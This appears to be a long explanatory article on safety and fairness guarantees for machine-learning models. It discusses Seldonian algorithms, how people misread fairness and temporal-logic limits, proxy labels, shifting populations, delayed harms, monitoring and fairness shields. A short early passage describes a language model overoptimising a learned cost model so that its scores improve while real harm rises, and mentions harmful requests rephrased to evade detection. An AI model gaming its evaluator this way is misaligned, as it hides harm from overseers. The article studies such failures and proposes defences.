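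In both experiments, the researchers used the same cost model to guide the training and to judge whether a language model was safe. As a check, they had one of OpenAI's models compare responses to 100 new prompts. For the Llama model, the OpenAI model rated the new method's response less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 46 cases, more harmful in 29 and equal in 25. This suggests a real improvement, but the ratings again came from a model, and the researchers report no human ratings of the final responses.

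### The cost model as the specification

The user in this design never writes down what counts as harm, so the cost model serves as the specification, and δ does not cover the cost model's errors. Chittepu and colleagues note that the guarantee can also weaken if people rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection.

The threshold is also hard to interpret. The formula above depends only on the difference between two costs, so adding 5 to every cost would leave every prediction unchanged. Safe RLHF adds training terms that push the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless responses below it. Chittepu and colleagues leave those terms out, so zero need not separate harmful responses from harmless ones. A hospital administrator could not say whether τ = −4 is strict or lax without reading responses with costs near −4. As with the severity scores for insulin, many harmless responses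 can also offset a very harmful one in the average.

Training can make errors in the cost model worse. Chittepu and colleagues point out that when a language model trains too hard against a learned reward, its score keeps rising while the quality of its responses falls. The same could happen with cost, because the search favors responses that the cost model scores as harmless, including any harmful ones it misjudges. The safety test cannot detect this, since it uses the same scores.

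A designer could avoid the problem by having people label the safety data directly. Suppose a hospital wants at most 1% of a chatbot's answers to be harmful, with 95% confidence (δ = 0.05). If clinicians read about 300 randomly chosen answers from the finished model and find none harmful, they can conclude from an exact binomial calculation, at that confidence level, that the limit is met. The cost model would still guide training, but the clinicians' labels would determine whether the finished model passes. The guarantee would apply to harm as the clinicians judge it, and they would need to read a new set of answers for each new model.

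### Which step the guarantee covers

Every design has to turn what the user means into a limit, and then make the system's behavior meet that limit.

| Design | From meaning to limit | From limit to behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence in a prompt | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| Translation into logic | No guarantee; several translations and human review catch some errors | The solver proves that an answer follows from the rules |
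| Learned harm score | No guarantee; the cost model may misjudge harm | The safety test limits the failure probability to about δ |

A designer could also combine translation with the safety test. A lender might type "approve men and women at about the same rate, within 15 points", and a language model would turn this into the formula that the lender built from blocks in the graphical editor. The Seldonian Toolkit's formula language is small, so translating into it should be easier than translating a refund policy. If the language model mistranslates 1% of these sentences and every lender sets δ = 0.05, up to 6% of lenders could receive a model that breaks the limit they meant. More data would let lenders choose a smaller δ but would not reduce the rate of mistranslation.

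Amazon's generated scenarios suggest a way to reduce errors in written limits. Before training, the software could show the lender approval rates that the formula forbids, such as 62% for men and 44% for women, and ask whether they are acceptable. If the lender says yes, either the formula or the original sentence is wrong.

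## What people misunderstand when they read or choose a limit

Showing a lender what a formula forbids helps only if the lender can tell whether it matches the limit they had in mind. A mismatch between the limit a person chose and the limit they meant is a specification error, which the safety test cannot detect. Several research groups have measured how well people understand rules like these, but none asked participants to set a failure probability.

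### Hiring rules in plain English

Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, surveyed 147 adults whose education and ethnicity roughly matched the US population. Participants read about a decision-maker, such as a hiring manager, who has to follow demographic parity. The survey put this in everyday words: if a certain share of applicants are women, the same share of job offers must go to women. Participants then answered nine questions about the rule, such as whether it always lets the manager make offers only to the most qualified applicants. (It doesn't.)

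The average score was 6.2 out of 9. Seven of the questions had only two possible answers, so someone guessing would get about half of those right. People who said they had applied only the given rule averaged 7.1, those who used their own idea of fairness averaged 4.9, and those who mixed the two averaged 4.7. About four in ten participants brought in their own ideas. They were worse at explaining the rule and less likely to dislike it, so the researchers conclude that these participants had misunderstood the rule rather than rejected it.

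In a second survey, 349 people each saw one of four hiring rules, this time with pictures. The rules were demographic parity, equal false negative rates (equal opportunity), equal false positive rates, and equalized odds (both error rates equal). After the researchers dropped questions that didn't measure understanding consistently, the average score was 53%. People with a bachelor's degree scored about 14 percentage points higher than people who had not finished high school.

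The false-negative rule was the hardest to understand, and participants scored about 11 points lower on it than on demographic parity. It requires the manager to turn down qualified men and qualified women at the same rate, and several participants didn't see why a manager would turn down qualified people at all. Only four of the nine questions worked well for this rule, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Still, a lender can add the same rule to a constraint by pressing one button in the Seldonian Toolkit's editor.

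People who understood the rule less also objected to it less. In the first survey, participants who disagreed with the rule averaged 7.0 on the questions, and those who agreed with it averaged 5.5. The same pattern appeared in the second survey, but it was weak (a correlation of about 0.11). A lender who circulates a proposed limit and hears no objections therefore can't assume people have given informed consent, since some may not know what the limit allows. Asking people whether they understand the limit may not help either, because in the second survey, participants' confidence that they could apply the rule was unrelated to their scores.

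### Recruiters, job seekers and borrowers

In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether professionals do better with rules from their own field. The participants, 35 human-resources employees and 35 job seekers, used a dashboard that showed how a job-matching algorithm treated different groups of invented candidates. The dashboard reported four fairness measures and combined them into an overall score, using weights the participants could change.

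Participants' median score on a test of how well they understood the dashboard was 39.6% before they did three tasks with it and 43.2% afterwards. Human-resources employees did no better than job seekers. People who were already familiar with fairness measures felt they understood the dashboard better (correlation 0.51), but their test scores were not reliably higher. Most of the test was about the dashboard's overall score, and only 16% of the points were for explaining the individual measures, so the results partly reflect how hard this dashboard is to read.

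Even so, 42 of the 70 participants correctly named the group that the algorithm treated worst. Another 14 gave unclear answers, typically naming an attribute, such as gender, instead of a group. Time spent on the task predicted success, but test scores didn't. The dashboard displays the worst-off groups prominently, so a user can find them without knowing what the scores measure.

Setting a limit requires more knowledge, including whether a higher number is better or worse. Even specialists can get this wrong. The dashboard's "impact ratio" is the disparate-impact ratio applied to job suggestions, so a value near 1 means nearly equal treatment. In their discussion, Verheyden and colleagues call it a misunderstanding to believe that a high ratio means the algorithm is fair, but that belief is correct by their own definition.

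In *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2025), 26 people without AI training assessed a model that rated applicants' credit as good or bad. In individual sessions of almost two hours, they decided which attributes mattered, picked a fairness measure for each one and set a tolerance. None of them chose demographic parity, one of the measures specialists use most. They most often chose counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person's result stay the same if only the attribute in question changes.

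The researchers asked participants to set a tolerance, described as "the maximum level of unfairness you are willing to accept", from 0% to 100%. For the most common combinations of attribute and measure, the average answers were between 3.2% and 6%, whereas specialists often allow 10% or 20%. The participants may want stricter limits than specialists do. They may also have chosen low numbers because the researchers called any gap "unfairness", and because the model was already trained, so participants didn't see any loss of accuracy when they picked a stricter limit.

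A strict tolerance also takes a lot of data to enforce. The participants were looking at data on 200 applicants. If a lender limited the gap in approval rates to 3.2 percentage points, a safety test using Hoeffding's inequality with δ = 0.05 would need about 8,600 records per group, even if the candidate model showed no gap.

Luo and colleagues left four other people out of the analysis because those four judged fairness by which facts the model uses, not by its outcomes. A limit on outcomes would not give them what they want.

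### Rules about the order of events

Some limits depend on when things happen. Linear temporal logic is a formal language for such rules, with operators for "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". The words look familiar, but their formal meanings can differ from ordinary English. Take this rule for an insulin pump:

suspended until recovered

In the formal language, the rule allows the pump to stay off indefinitely after blood sugar recovers, though many people would assume that the pump restarts then. The rule also requires blood sugar to recover eventually, so a day when it never recovers breaks the rule even if the pump stayed off all day.

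*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) reports both misunderstandings of "until" among students and researchers. Participants explained formulas in English and wrote formulas for English sentences.

| | Wrong explanations | Wrong formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who had used the language | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students who reasoned aloud | 24% | 47% |

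The most common mistake people made when writing formulas was leaving out "always". For example, a physician might write "if blood sugar is low, the alarm is on at the next reading". Without "always" in front, the formula applies only to the first reading of the day, so the alarm can stay silent after later low readings.

The 57 students made these errors even after attending four lectures and completing a lab and two assignments. The researchers did better, which suggests that experience helps, but more than a quarter of their formulas were still wrong.

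Reviewing a limit is harder than explaining a formula, because the user must decide whether the limit rules out everything they want to prevent. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, studied this with 62 people and a simple game of capture the flag on a grid. Each participant saw 30 rules in signal temporal logic, a related language. For each rule, they judged whether a team that obeyed it would always win, whether the team might lose, or whether no plan could satisfy the rule.

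On average, participants answered correctly 45% of the time. Half of the rules in the experiment guaranteed a win, so a person who approved every rule would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to approve rules, and they were wrong more often than right about rules that allowed the team to lose. This is the more dangerous error because a user who makes it will accept a limit that permits the harm they wanted to prevent.

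The 13 participants who knew formal logic well tended to score only somewhat higher than the others, and they were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. A doctor might do better with rules about insulin than these participants did with an unfamiliar game, but Siu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people reasoned less strictly about formulas that referred to real things, because they relied on what they knew about them.

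### Misreading δ and the tolerance

People can also easily confuse the two numbers in a behavioral constraint, the tolerance for the model's behavior and the failure probability δ. Both are usually small decimals, and a phrase like "the maximum level of unfairness you are willing to accept" could seem to describe either.

Suppose a lender wants a model to refuse at most 10% of the applicants who would repay. The constraint is

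FNR − 0.10 ≤ 0, with δ = 0.05

where FNR is the false negative rate. The safety data include 1,000 applicants who would repay, and the software uses a t-test. The table shows how the result changes when the lender misreads one of the numbers.

| What the lender wants | Tolerance | δ | Highest refusal rate in the safety data that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 10% wrongly refused, with a 5% failure probability | 0.10 | 0.05 | 8.5% |
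| At most 1% wrongly refused, but takes δ for this rate | 0.10 | 0.01 | 8.0% |
| 95% confidence, but takes δ for the confidence | 0.10 | 0.95 | 11.6% |
| No more wrong refusals than now, but hasn't checked the current rate | 0.10 | 0.05 | 8.5% |

**Mistaking δ for the rate of harm.** The lender in the second row wants to protect 99% of good applicants and enters 0.01 as δ. This makes the test slightly stricter, but the returned model may still refuse up to 10% of good applicants. The lender's intended limit has a tolerance of 0.01 and δ at 0.05, and a model would pass only if it refused at most 5 of the 1,000.

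**People may confuse δ with 1 − δ.** For 95% confidence, the correct δ is 0.05. Entering 0.95 instead puts the test's "upper bound" below the refusal rate in the safety data, so a model that refuses 11.6% of good applicants in those data passes a 10% limit. A model whose true refusal rate is 11% has about a 74% chance of passing, compared with less than 1% at δ = 0.05.

**Choosing a tolerance without knowing the current value.** Suppose the lender's staff now wrongly refuse 4% of good applicants. A limit of 10% would allow a model that makes this error two and a half times as often, even though the limit sounds strict. If the staff wrongly refuse 25%, the same limit could block a much better model. A model that wrongly refuses 12% would almost certainly fail the test, and the lender would be left with its current process.

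We don't know how often people make these mistakes. Software could prevent some of them without teaching the user any statistics. For example, it could ask for confirmation when someone enters a δ above 0.5 and display the current rate next to the tolerance box. A lender who wants no deterioration could also write the limit relative to the current rate, as in the insulin example.

### Plain words and worked cases

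Restating a formula in plain words may not help people understand it correctly. Siu and colleagues showed participants some rules as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. Participants preferred the text, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between formats. The surveys by Saha and colleagues presented hiring rules in plain English, and many people still misunderstood them. Amazon's service also displays its rules in structured English, which probably makes them more pleasant to review but may not help customers find mistakes.

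Another approach is to have people work through examples. In *STL*, a follow-up to the capture-the-flag study, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) asked 55 people to judge whether each of ten rules guaranteed a win. One group only gave answers. The other two groups first had to draw example paths that obeyed the rule. People who thought the rule guaranteed a win had to draw three winning paths, and those who thought it didn't had to draw one losing path. For one of these two groups, software also checked whether each path obeyed the rule.

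| | Correct judgments | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew examples | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew examples and got feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

This study offered only two answers, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Drawing examples nearly doubled the time, but the differences in accuracy were small enough to be due to chance. With about 15 people per group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Without feedback, about a third of the paths people drew broke the rule they were supposed to illustrate.

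One participant's useful strategy was to imagine that the robot wanted to lose and look for a way the rule would let it. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could find such counterexamples automatically and show them to users.

Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, built a tool that does something similar. It works as follows:

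1. A person describes a rule in ordinary language, and a language model proposes several formulas.
2. The software finds a case that one formula allows and another forbids.
3. The person judges whether the case should be allowed.
4. The software uses the answers to eliminate formulas, until one or none is left.

The researchers tested the tool on text patterns, temporal logic and rules about who may access data. It worked significantly better than showing people the formulas, and it helped them notice when none of the formulas was right. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test with people who knew essentially no temporal logic. These participants judged a median of 8 cases to choose among three candidate formulas and 13 to choose among nine.

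This is the most promising remedy so far, probably because the software finds the informative cases, which is the hard part. The same idea could help a lender choose between fairness measures. In the earlier example of 200 loan applications, demographic parity ruled out a result that equal opportunity allowed. The software could show the lender such a result to judge, without naming either measure.

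Nobody appears to have tested this on statistical limits. People also make mistakes when they judge cases. Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *Choose, Don't Label* that labeled examples often contain errors and may not reflect what the user wants. They propose multiple-choice questions instead. Siu and colleagues similarly suggest asking users which of several rules is right, since people too readily approve a rule when it is the only one shown.

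### Warnings and previews

Software can also show users the consequences of their choices while they build a model. Li and Toxtli-Hernández (2026), in *Eliciting Fairness via Micro-Ethics Embedded Interfaces for Machine Learning Workflows*, tested this with a tool that trains models without programming. They gave 34 people ten minutes to build the most accurate model they could for predicting mortgage approvals. Half saw only their models' accuracy. The others also got a warning when they selected race, gender or ethnicity as an input, and after training they saw a chart of how often the model correctly predicted approval for each group.

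| | Accuracy only | Warning and chart |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive attributes used, out of 3 | 2.35 | 1.12 |
| Largest gap between groups in correctly predicted approvals | 0.142 | 0.047 |
| Usability score, out of 100 | 72.1 | 68.0 |
| How acceptable people found their own model, out of 7 | 3.60 | 3.05 |

Only the first two differences were statistically significant. A short warning and a simple chart can therefore change what people build, even under time pressure. It's unclear which of the two made the difference, because everyone in the second group got both. Participants may also have followed the warning without understanding the problem. That worked here, but leaving out a sensitive attribute doesn't always reduce a gap. The researchers excluded 14 of the 48 people they recruited, for failing attention checks or not following the instructions.

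The participants didn't set any limits, so the experiment shows only that previews can influence decisions. For a behavioral constraint, a preview could show the lender how many good applicants a model that just met the limit would refuse, next to the number the staff refuse now. This would address the mistake of choosing a tolerance without knowing the current value.

Verheyden and colleagues recommend adding short quizzes, since people's confidence is a poor guide to their understanding. Their example question is whether the overall score would go up, go down or stay the same if one measure got worse. A lender could get a similar question before training starts: "If you lower δ from 0.05 to 0.01, may the model refuse fewer good applicants, more, or the same number?" The correct answer is "the same number", and a lender who answers "fewer" has probably mistaken δ for the rate of harm. Such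 quizzes are easy to add, but there is no evidence yet that they lead people to choose better limits.

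## Limits that are met while harm continues

Harm can continue even when a lender writes exactly the limit they meant, understands it and gets a model that meets it. The algorithm calculates the constraint function g from certain recorded facts about one population over one period. Harm can come from anything outside those records, and a smaller δ does not prevent it.

### Labels that stand in for what matters

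Models that predict crime usually learn from arrests, because nobody has a record of every crime. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier research on the feedback loop this can create, in which police watch high-crime neighborhoods more closely and so record more crimes there.

In two hypothetical neighborhoods, the same share of residents commit offenses, but police catch 60% of offenders in one and 30% in the other. A model flags residents as high-risk, and the user requires its false positive rate to be the same in both neighborhoods. In the records, anyone the police did not arrest counts as innocent.

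| | Heavily policed | Lightly policed |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Offenders | 100 | 100 |
| Arrested | 60 | 30 |
| Flagged, out of those not arrested | 94 of 940 (10%) | 97 of 970 (10%) |
| Uncaught offenders among those flagged | 32 | 56 |
| Flagged, out of the truly innocent | 62 of 900 (6.9%) | 41 of 900 (4.6%) |

The model meets the limit because the recorded false positive rates are equal, but it flags innocent people one and a half times as often in the heavily policed neighborhood. Collecting more arrest records would not reveal this difference, because the safety test would only estimate the recorded rates more precisely.

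The solution is to measure the quantity of interest directly in a random sample, even if that is expensive. A hospital could have specialists re-examine some patients instead of relying on billing codes. Victim surveys can at least show whether arrest figures exaggerate the difference in crime between neighborhoods.

Sometimes the label is missing altogether. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) points out that lenders and employers never observe how the people they rejected would have done. A lender therefore can't calculate a false negative rate from its own records alone, because it doesn't know which refused applicants would have repaid. To estimate the rate, it could approve a random 2% of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. With 5,000 refusals, this would mean 100 extra loans. If 60 were repaid, then about 3,000 of the 5,000 applicants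 would probably have repaid. The lender pays for the defaults, and random decisions are harder to justify in other settings, such as bail.

### Closing a gap by serving one group worse

In the earlier example of 200 loan applications, the model refused 10% of the reliable borrowers in group A and 20% of those in group B. Suppose the lender now limits the gap between these rates to 5 percentage points. It can meet that limit in two simple ways.

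| | Group A, wrongly refused | Group B, wrongly refused | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6 of 60 (10%) | 8 of 40 (20%) | 0.10 |
| Group B gets better service | 6 of 60 (10%) | 6 of 40 (15%) | 0.05 |
| Group A gets worse service | 9 of 60 (15%) | 8 of 40 (20%) | 0.05 |

The last row is an example of leveling down, which means reducing inequality by making the better-off group worse off without helping anyone else. The algorithm selects whichever option scores better on its objective. Approving more people in group B may also mean approving more who default, so refusing three additional reliable borrowers in group A could score better.

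A minimum level of service for each group blocks this. The lender can keep the limit on the gap and add two more:

(FNR | [A]) <= 0.10 and (FNR | [B]) <= 0.15

The model in the last row breaks both. A single limit on the worse of the two rates, max((FNR | [A]), (FNR | [B])) <= 0.15, would force group B's rate to improve but still let group A's rise to 15%.

Each minimum level needs some slack, because a model passes the safety test only if its measured result is better than the level by a margin. With 1,000 reliable borrowers from group A in the safety data and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's margin is about 3.9 percentage points. A model that kept group A's refusal rate at 10% would therefore fail a limit of 10%. To pass, it would have to refuse at most 6.1% of these borrowers. A lender who wants to prevent a large increase in refusals without requiring a decrease should set the limit at around 14%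 or collect more data.

Valdrighi and colleagues study the same distinction in the objective function, comparing a penalty on the gap between groups with a penalty on the worse-off group's burden. Under their assumptions, putting more weight on the gap can lower the advantaged group's approval rate, while putting more on the worse-off group's burden never lowers either group's rate.

### When the population changes

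The original guarantee assumes that future cases come from the same population as the data. In the next example, a lender allows a gap of up to 0.15 between two groups' approval rates, and its model treats urban and rural applicants differently.

| | Group A approved | Group B approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban applicants | 70% | 65% | 0.05 |
| Rural applicants | 60% | 35% | 0.25 |
| All applicants, if 80% are urban | 68% | 59% | 0.09 |
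| All applicants, if 40% are urban | 64% | 47% | 0.17 |

If 80% of applicants in each group are urban when the lender collects its data, the model meets the limit. If the lender then expands into the countryside and the urban share falls to 40%, the same model breaks the limit, although it treats each kind of applicant as before.

Giguere, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, developed a Seldonian algorithm for this problem. The user names the attribute whose proportions may change, here urban or rural residence, and gives either the new proportions or a range for each, but doesn't need to supply data from the new population.

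If the user knows the new proportions, the safety test can weight each record by its type's new share divided by its old share, then compute an upper bound on g from the weighted records. Urban records get a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and rural ones 0.6/0.2 = 3. As with insulin policies, large weights require more data. In this case, the test needs nine times as many records to get the same margin under Hoeffding's inequality.

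If the user gives only a range, the algorithm looks for the mix of applicants with the highest upper bound, and returns the model only if that bound is zero or below. A lender who expects between 60% and 80% urban applicants could get this model with enough data, because the largest gap in that range is 0.13. With a range of 40% to 80%, the algorithm would have to find a model that treats rural applicants more equally, or return NSF. A wider range protects against more possible mixes of applicants but makes it harder to get a model.

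In tests on US census records and on data linking Brazilian university entrance exams to students' later results, the algorithm's models stayed fair when the proportions changed, while models from existing fairness methods did not. The guarantee assumes that only the proportions change. It no longer applies if a recession makes rural applicants less likely to repay, or if the urban share falls below the stated range.

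### When the effect comes later

A decision can also change the people it affects. Liu and colleagues model this for credit scores. A repaid loan raises the borrower's score, and a default lowers it, so the expected change for someone with score x who gets a loan is

Δ(x) = c₊·ρ(x) + c₋·(1 − ρ(x))

where ρ(x) is the probability of repayment, c₊ is the gain from repaying and c₋ is the (negative) change from defaulting. Refused applicants keep their scores.

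Suppose repaying a loan adds 50 points to a borrower's credit score and defaulting subtracts 100. On average, a loan helps borrowers whose probability of repaying is above two-thirds. The bank earns $1,000 on a repaid loan and loses $4,000 on a default, so on average it profits only when that probability is above 0.8. It has 900 applicants from a large group, 60% of whom have a 0.9 probability of repaying and the rest 0.5. It also has 100 applicants from a small, disadvantaged group: 10 with a probability of 0.9, 20 with 0.7 and 70 with 0.5.

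Without a limit, the bank lends to 60% of the large group and 10% of the small one. If it must lend to both at the same rate, the most profitable rate is 60%, because profits from the large group outweigh losses on the small one.

| Share of the small group that gets loans | Change in the group's average score |
|---|---|
| 10% (no limit) | +3.5 |
| 30% | +4.5 |
| 40% | +2.0 |
| 60% (equal rates) | −3.0 |

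The bank achieves perfect demographic parity, but the group it was supposed to help ends up with lower scores. Liu and colleagues call such a decline active harm. They describe the result at 40% as relative harm, because scores rise but by less than they would have without any limit.

"Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning" proves that requiring a bank to approve loans at equal rates across groups can raise, lower or leave unchanged the disadvantaged group's average credit score. The same is true of requiring equal approval rates among people who would repay. In some settings, only the first rule causes a decline. Experiments with credit scores from 2003 agreed with the theory, but the researchers had to assume how much each loan would change a score. They also found that these rules do harm in fewer cases when the bank underestimates how likely the disadvantaged group is to repay, because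 the extra loans then go to better borrowers than the bank thinks.

The later effects can also favor fairness. Valdrighi and colleagues use a similar model in which applicants return after their scores have changed. A borrower just below the bank's break-even point may repay and come back as a safer customer, so lending to more of the disadvantaged group can eventually benefit both the group and the bank. In their experiments with credit-score data, for each policy that gave fairness very little weight, some fairer policy did better for the bank, on the fairness measure or on both, and worse on neither.

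However, the same paper shows that common measures can improve because people are worse off. When a borrower has a 50% chance of repaying, a model can be right only half the time. If that borrower defaults and the chance drops to 20%, the model can reach 80% accuracy by refusing the next application. False negative rates can mislead in a similar way. If a hospital's model denies treatment to a patient who would have responded, the patient may deteriorate until the treatment would no longer work. A second refusal then doesn't count as a false negative.

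### Limits on long-term outcomes

If the user cares about what happens to people later, the constraint can measure that directly. Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, define

g(θ) = τ − E[I | C]

where I is a measured long-term outcome, such as an applicant's savings rate two years after the decision, C selects a group and τ is the lowest acceptable average. The user doesn't need a formula for how decisions affect savings, as Liu and colleagues do for credit scores. The algorithm estimates the effect from past decisions by importance sampling, as for insulin policies.

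Suppose an old model approved each of 100 similar applicants with probability 0.5. Two years later, the 50 it approved are saving 8% of their income on average and the 50 it refused are saving 5%, for an overall average of 6.5%. A new model would approve each with probability 0.8, so the approved applicants get a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and the refused ones 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The estimated savings rate under the new model is (50 × 1.6 × 8% + 50 × 0.4 × 5%)/100 = 7.4%. If τ is the current average of 6.5% (itself an estimate), the estimate of g is 6.5% − 7.4% = −0.9 percentage points, to which the safety test adds its usual margin.

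The lender must have recorded each applicant's characteristics and group, the old model's decision and its probability, and the long-term outcome. The old model must also have had some chance of making every decision the new one might make. Weber and colleagues note that many classifiers give every label a probability above zero, but this helps only if the lender draws decisions at random from those probabilities.

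The researchers tested the method on records of young people in US foster care, using a model that predicts whether they will have a full-time job after leaving care. They required that the long-term outcome be no worse than under the old model for either white or Black youth, with δ = 0.1 for each group. In 500 trials at each data size, the new algorithm never returned a model that broke either limit. Algorithms that enforced ordinary fairness definitions always broke at least the limit for Black youth.

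The new algorithm returned no model with fewer than 1,000 records, and returned one 91% of the time with 4,096. At 1,000 records its accuracy was 83%, while the other methods exceeded 90%, but the difference shrank with more data.

The researchers simulated the long-term outcomes in this experiment with a formula that added random noise to a benefit for each positive prediction. A group's average outcome therefore depended only on the share of its members who got positive predictions, so the constraint amounted to a minimum rate of positive predictions for each group. The experiment supports the statistical guarantee, but it doesn't show that the method would improve anyone's life after foster care.

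Waiting for outcomes also makes the data old. If the lender measures savings after two years, every usable record is at least two years old. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee holds only if the world has not changed since then.

### Harms nobody listed

An algorithm can change anything its limits don't cover. Suppose a model decides both who gets a loan and how large it is, and the lender limits only the gap in approval rates. Before the limit, 30 of 100 applicants in group B got $10,000 each, or $300,000 in total. A new model meets the limit by approving 40 of the 100, but it reduces the lender's risk by cutting each loan to $6,000. The gap in approval rates closes, but the group receives $60,000 less credit.

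Once someone notices the harm, it is simple to add a limit on the average amount lent per applicant in each group, but it is hard to think of that limit beforehand. Basir (2025), in *The Social Responsibility Stack*, proposes that organizations map likely side effects on people's habits, institutions and communities before they build safeguards. In one of the paper's examples, a city recommends civic information to residents based on what they click. Groups that rarely click are mapped as likely to lose visibility, which suggests a limit on how unevenly the system distributes attention. The proposal is conceptual, and Basir does not measure how many harms such maps would catch.

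### Monitoring after release

Monitoring can reveal harms that nobody anticipated, as long as someone records or reports them. If a model seriously harms one person in 1,000, a hospital has a 95% chance of seeing at least one case among its first 3,000 patients. Because monitoring detects a harm only after a patient has suffered it, it is better suited to reversible harms than to deaths.

Hoag and colleagues suggest auditing finished models with discrimination-testing software when new data become available. Basir's design checks error rates for each group continuously. If a gap exceeds the organization's limit, the system alerts staff or triggers a rollback to an earlier version. People keep the final say over major changes.

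A simple trigger can cause many false alarms. Suppose a triage model misses 10% of urgent cases in both of two groups, and a hospital reviews 100 urgent cases per group each week. If the hospital withdraws the model whenever the observed gap in miss rates exceeds 10 percentage points, there is about a 50% probability that it will withdraw the model within a year by chance alone. Confidence sequences avoid this problem, but they take longer to detect a real change.

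Adding a limit after each surprise also requires more data, because the limits have to share the total failure probability and each one then needs more records. The records that revealed the harm should not also be used as safety data, since the user chose the new limit after seeing them. Older records may lack the necessary information. A lender will have loan amounts on file, but a clinic that finds patients skipping meals to suit a new insulin calculator probably never recorded meals. It would have to go back to the old calculator while it collected new data.

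### Correcting decisions during use

Another approach is to change individual decisions as the system makes them. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) introduces fairness shields, programs that watch a sequence of decisions and override some of them to keep the groups' results within a limit over a fixed period or a series of periods. The shields are designed to do this while disrupting the system's decisions as little as possible.

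These shields can be abrupt. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Energy Shields for Fairness*, use the example of two companies that bid equally for advertising space, so each should get about half of the ads. A simple shield might do nothing until one company's share is about to fall below 40%, then override every decision that would push it lower. The new shield instead overrides decisions at random, with a probability that grows as the shares become more unequal. One version uses

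probability of override = 4 × (share − 0.5)²

and applies it only to decisions that favor the company already ahead. At a share of 60%, it overrides 4% of those decisions, and at 70% it overrides 16%.

In the long run, the share of decisions a shield overrides depends on how biased the original system is. If the system gives one company 65% of the ads and the designer wants 50%, the shield ends up overriding 15% of all decisions. At that point, retraining the model may be better.

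Cano and colleagues prove that the long-run share reaches the target if the designer sets the override probabilities correctly for the system's bias. They also bound the probability that the share is outside a tolerated range at any given time. For an unbiased system and a range of 40% to 60%, this bound falls below 5% only after about 11,800 decisions, although their software can calculate the risk for earlier decisions more precisely.

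The guarantees become weaker if the system's behavior keeps changing in unknown ways. The shield in the formula above then ensures only that the long-run share stays between 25% and 75%. In simulations, the shields still helped when the system's bias rose and fell over time, but these tests used artificial decisions rather than real advertisements or loans.

The method also works for approval rates in two groups. In the loan example, where the model approves 62% of group A and 44% of group B, a shield could reduce the gap from 0.18 to 0.15 by overriding about 1.5% of decisions, if the groups are equally large. It would do this partly by leveling down, refusing some group A applicants whom the model had approved, and partly by approving some group B applicants whom the model had refused. Because the overrides are random, two identical applicants could get different answers. A designer could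 let the shield change only refusals into approvals, but the published guarantees are for a shield that makes both kinds of change.

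## When limits conflict and when stakeholders disagree

When a lender adds a limit each time a new harm comes to light, each addition makes it harder to find a model that meets them all, and some combinations are impossible for any model to meet. The people affected may also disagree about which limits to set.

### The probability of breaking at least one limit

Each limit in a Seldonian algorithm has its own δ. With three limits at δ = 0.05 each, the separate guarantees allow a probability of up to 0.15 that the returned model breaks at least one. Suppose an algorithm tests three candidate models in turn and returns the first one that passes, and each candidate breaks a different limit and meets the other two. Each candidate has up to a 0.05 chance of passing by luck, so the algorithm breaks each limit in at most 5% of runs but can return a model that breaks one of them in up to 15%.

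The user can bring the total down to 0.05 by dividing δ equally among the three limits, which gives each 0.0167. In the lender's test of approval rates, this raises the requirement from 1,370 records per group to about 1,710. With ten limits, the test would need about 2,090 records per group.

The shares don't have to be equal. If only one of three limits is hard to meet, the lender can give it 0.04 and the others 0.005 each. Testing the hard limit then requires about 1,440 records per group, and the others may require fewer if the candidate meets them by a wide margin. A physician might prefer to give the most dangerous harm the smallest share. In either case, the user must choose the shares before seeing the safety data.

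The regression and classification algorithms of Thomas and colleagues don't need this division. They pick a single candidate before the safety test and return it only if it passes for every limit. A candidate that breaks a limit can pass that limit's test only by luck, with probability at most δ, and the other tests can only lower its chances of being returned. The total failure probability is therefore at most the largest δ rather than the sum of the δs. Dividing δ is still necessary if an algorithm tests several candidates, or if the lender wants to tell a regulator that all three upper bounds are correct with 95% confidence.

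Extra limits require more data even in the single-candidate design, because an acceptable model has to pass every test. If it has a 90% chance of passing each of three tests, its chance of passing all three could be as low as 70%.

### Limits that cannot hold together

Some limits contradict each other, and then more data doesn't help. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, study models that give each person a score between 0 and 1, such as the estimated probability of having a disease. They consider three conditions:

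- Scores are calibrated in each group, so that 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 have the disease.
- People who have the disease get the same average score in both groups.
- People who don't have it get the same average score in both groups.

They prove that a model can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the disease is equally common in both groups. To see why, let p be the share of a group that has the disease (the base rate), y the average score of those who have it and x the average score of those who don't. Calibration makes the group's overall average score equal to p, so

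p·y + (1 − p)·x = p, which means x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

Suppose a system flags 70% of the true cases in each of two groups, and 70% of the people it flags in each group are true cases. If true cases make up 20% of one group and 40% of the other, the system must wrongly flag 7.5% of the people who are not true cases in the first group and 20% in the second. These false positive rates can be equal only if true cases are equally common in both groups or every prediction is right.

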